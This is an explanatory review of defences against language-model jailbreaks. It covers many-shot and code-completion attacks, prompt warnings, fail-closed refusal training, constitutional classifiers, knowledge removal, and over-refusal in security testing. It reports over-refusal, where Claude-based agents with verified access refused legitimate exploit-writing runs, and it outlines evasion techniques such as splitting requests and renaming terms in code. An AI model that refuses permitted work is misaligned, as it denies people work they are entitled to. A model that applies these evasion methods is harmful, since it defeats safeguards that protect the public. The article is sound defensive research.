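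The two teams' findings may conflict less than they seem to. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels in their training data, and report that without them the model did not generalise beyond its training set. But Anthropic also set a harder test. It trained its model on at most ten demonstrations and tested it on up to 30, so the model had to generalise to prompts longer than any in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained theirs on as many as 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested it on no more than 48. The training method could also matter, because in OLMo harmless demonstrations stopped raising harmful compliance only after preference optimisation.

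Ackerman and Panickssery found no sign of the damage to in-context learning that Anthropic had feared, in the one task they tested. The model saw up to 64 examples of a string of ones and zeros with each digit relabelled as odd or even, and then had to relabel a new string. The fine-tuned and original models did about equally well. This is encouraging, but the test is narrow, and the training data included puzzles meant to protect this ability. Other tasks, such as learning a translator's style from 200 examples, might suffer more.

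The other drawbacks were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful, and its score on a general conversation test barely changed (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original). But in long friendly conversations, judges who compared the two models' responses preferred the original's about twice as often or more. The fine-tuned model explained less and made fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied training set to fix this.

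### Adding refusals or a warning to the prompt

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can instead add text to every prompt, such as the examples of refusals that Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed. Anthropic tested this defence on Claude 2.0 against an attack with 205 harmful demonstrations and a final request in the deception category. The attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%.

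That drop is smaller than the gap between two of Anthropic's measurements without any defence, so the refusals may have made no real difference. The rate for deception at 205 demonstrations was 73% in its main experiment and 61% in this one.

The position of the refusals may be part of the reason. Anthropic placed them before the harmful demonstrations, as far as possible from the final request. Dai and Patel later found that harmful examples had the most effect when they came last. Their prompts contained harmless answered requests and no refusals, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that defensive text would work better at the end of the prompt.

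A written warning worked far better than the refusals. Anthropic added text before and after the user's prompt cautioning the model against jailbreaks, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. The trend was similar with fewer demonstrations. The warning may have worked better because it is an instruction, which these models are trained to follow, or because its second half comes right after the request. Wording outside the user's control can still matter a great deal in newer models, as the effect of the website system prompt on Fable 5.1 shows.

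Besides the 2% figure, a developer would need to know how the warning affects ordinary use, which Anthropic left to future work. A model given a warning about jailbreaks with every prompt might treat a harmless page of translation examples as an attack, or decline questions about kitchen knives. The experiment also covered only one model and one category of request, using standard many-shot prompts. An attacker who knew about the warning could write demonstrations in which the assistant is given a similar warning and answers anyway, and the model might learn to ignore it. This is speculative, but it follows directly from how demonstrations work.

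### Defences against code prompts

Liang and colleagues tried several existing defences against their own code-completion attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time on an undefended Llama model.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering, Llama Guard | Screen text for signs of an attack or of harm | 76–100% |
| SafeChain | Trains a model to reason safely | 94% |
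| Fine-tuning on the attack | Adds code attacks to the safety training | 62% |
| Safepath | Steers the start of a model's reasoning | 42% |
| Representation bending | Alters internal states linked to harm | 38% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt internal states linked to harm | 8% |
| SelfDefend | Uses a language model to check the prompt | 4–14% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. A half-written program for printing a sponge recipe has high probability, which would explain why the filter did so little here. Llama Guard is a model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe, and it may have the same gap in coverage as the models it protects.

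Circuit-breaker training pushes the internal states that accompany harmful output towards states that produce nonsense. A user who gets the cookery assistant to begin a cake recipe would then receive a few words of it followed by garbage. This could generalise well to code because the training targets states tied to the recipe itself, even when the recipe is inside a program. Fine-tuning on examples of the attack instead teaches the model to recognise a kind of prompt, which may be harder to learn from 500 examples.

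These figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many ordinary programming requests each defence would disrupt, which is the main practical question for a coding assistant. The same question applies to a simpler defence, removing comments from code before the model reads it. Liang and colleagues found that this made code-based attacks much less successful, but it also removes the explanations programmers write to tell readers, including models, what the code is for.

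### Giving a model more than one way to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that ordinary refusals have a single point of failure. In four models, removing one direction from the internal activations disabled refusals, and six jailbreaks weakened the signal along that direction. They compare this to an electric lock that fails open, releasing when the power is cut, and they wanted refusals that fail closed, like a lock that stays shut.

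Their training method repeats the same cycle ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it from the activations, along with every direction found in earlier cycles.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its responses to harmless requests close to the original model's.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the second step replaces each hidden state $h$ with

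$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

The subtraction leaves nothing along those directions, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. Llama-3-8B evidently did. Removing all ten directions from the finished model raised its rate of harmful responses only from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong removed only the latest direction in each training cycle, instead of all of them, the rate in the same test was 97%.

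The new method cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks from about 28% to 1.6% across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A rival method, which trains against disturbances to a model's activations, cut it to 2.1%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Even with the new method, an attack that rearranges the text of a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B.

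Coalson and Hong report that with the defence, their models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, more than with the other defences. That average combines everyday requests with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Compliance with everyday requests hardly changed, but on XSTest it fell from an average of 92% without the defence to 80% with it. For Llama-2-7B it fell from 72% to 46%. The additional refusals therefore mostly affect people whose harmless questions sound alarming, such as someone asking the cookery assistant how to kill yeast.

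None of the six attacks in the main comparison used many-shot prompts or code completion. Redundant refusal signals should help if a code prompt suppresses only one of them. They would help much less if the model never connects the half-written program with cake, because then none of the signals would start.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding vectors to Llama's activations to help it distinguish its own words from invented ones. Weak vectors didn't stop many-shot jailbreaks, and vectors strong enough to stop them also disrupted normal learning from the prompt.

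### Filters around the model

Demonstrations and unfinished programs weaken refusals in the model that writes the response. A safety classifier is a separate model that only has to decide whether text is allowed, so it has no pattern of answers to continue or program to finish. If it is given only the output, the demonstrations are not part of its input.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such filters at Anthropic. They began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For the cookery assistant, it might permit explanations of how baking powder works and prohibit quantities for a sponge cake. A language model without safety training then wrote many requests and responses of both kinds. The team translated and reworded them, added known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless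 text.

The input classifier reads the prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier reads the response as it appears and, at every token, estimates the probability that the whole response will be harmful. The response stops when the estimate passes a threshold, so a false positive can cut off a harmless response, such as a recipe, mid-sentence.

The paper's best-known results come from two different versions of the defence. An early prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak drew out even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on all ten questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic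 on Anthropic's website, which made it impractical to use.

The later version, with a constitution limited to chemical weapons, was practical. In an automated test that included unfamiliar types of attack, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost. With a constitution covering the wider range of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.7% of traffic, so broader protection seems to lead to more refusals. Human testers did not attack the chemical-weapons version directly.

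None of the successful attacks on the prototype used many-shot jailbreaking. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers defend against it, which is plausible given how they work. The best reports mostly reworded questions to sound innocent or drew out very long responses that scored well with the grader. But if those methods were easier, participants had little reason to persist with a many-shot attack, so the lack of successful ones is weaker evidence than a count of failed attempts would be.

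### Reading the prompt and response together

Filters that check the prompt and the response separately can both miss an attack. An attacker can scatter a request through a long harmless text, such as a large program, so that the input classifier doesn't flag it. The attacker can also have the model answer in coded terms that mean nothing without the prompt. If the prompt has renamed butter, sugar and flour as three kinds of paint, the output classifier will treat a recipe as decorating advice.

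Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the response alongside the prompt. It was more robust but cost half as much again to run, so they added a cheap first stage. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, which takes the activations $\psi$ that the protected model has already computed and turns them into a probability of harm:

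$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \psi + b).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation. Training averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and a weighted combination of the probe and classifier scores determined whether to block that traffic.

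The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got at least half the detail an unprotected model gives on more than five of the test's eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
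| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. If the older system still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

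They also call the final system the most robust because it had only one breach in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's breach rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, with an almost 50% chance of one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Attempts by the same tester are hardly independent, so these small counts are even less informative.

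During the bounty programme, no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found such jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Filters of this kind make an attack harder but not impossible.

Defences can also make a successful attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up the request and disguised the response, using harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A recipe that gets past the filter this way may therefore contain the wrong quantities.

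A filter covers only the subjects in its constitution. One that screens for weapons information would not stop a many-shot prompt from making Claude 2.0 abusive, or a code prompt from producing a fraudulent email. Developers could add more subjects, but the jump from 0.38 percentage points to 1.7% in the 2025 tests suggests that this might increase refusals, at least with the older design.

### Leaving knowledge out

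If a cookery assistant had never learned to bake, it could not give a good cake recipe, however the request was framed. Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model is especially attractive to companies that publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloads it can run it without filters and train away its refusals.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried a partial version of this defence with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from its reinforcement learning tasks to reduce hacking ability while keeping general programming skill. The model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

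The new model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the predecessor's score as 33%. Removing the material therefore prevented about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

One reason may be that the removal came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as sharing its predecessor's base and differing mainly in post-training, so it would have kept whatever the base had already learned about security. Another reason is that finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as writing a good one, so removing the remaining security knowledge would probably damage the model's ordinary programming ability too.

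Missing knowledge also affects every user. A model can in principle decide whether to refuse based on who is asking and why, but if it is worse at finding software flaws, it is less useful to the people trying to fix them. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check their own software.

### Refusing legitimate security work

Security testing shows the harm of over-refusal most clearly, because the legitimate task and the harmful one can be identical. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to find vulnerabilities in 13 Android apps and write working exploits in a test environment. The two agents built on Anthropic models had the company's cyber-verified access but still refused in 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues saw no refusals in the available transcripts of the other three agents, which used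 two OpenAI models and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

These rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.05% of traffic that the weapons filter refused, but the subjects, safeguards and denominators all differ. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a security tester, and a system refuses 40% of those requests and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate would be only 0.04%. A developer who reports only the share of all traffic refused can easily miss how much the refusals hinder testers.

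The refusals also varied by task in ways that are hard to predict. When the agents had the packaged app but not its source code, Opus 4.8 refused in 34.6% of runs that called for a malicious app on the victim's phone and in 4.3% of runs that called for a remote attack. Opus 5 refused at similar rates in both, 46.2% and 43.5%.

Opus 5 refused more often than Opus 4.8 but still found more distinct vulnerabilities, ten compared with nine. The best agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 14. Opus 5 may be more capable than Opus 4.8, and it might have found more without the refusals. Zhang and colleagues note that the figures for the two Opus agents reflect both their skill at building exploits and blocking by the provider.

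A refusal partway through a long task is also an unreliable safeguard. Of the 66 runs in which the agent refused, 51 ended with the refusal, but 11 of the 66 still produced a working exploit because the agent had saved one before refusing or continued working afterwards.
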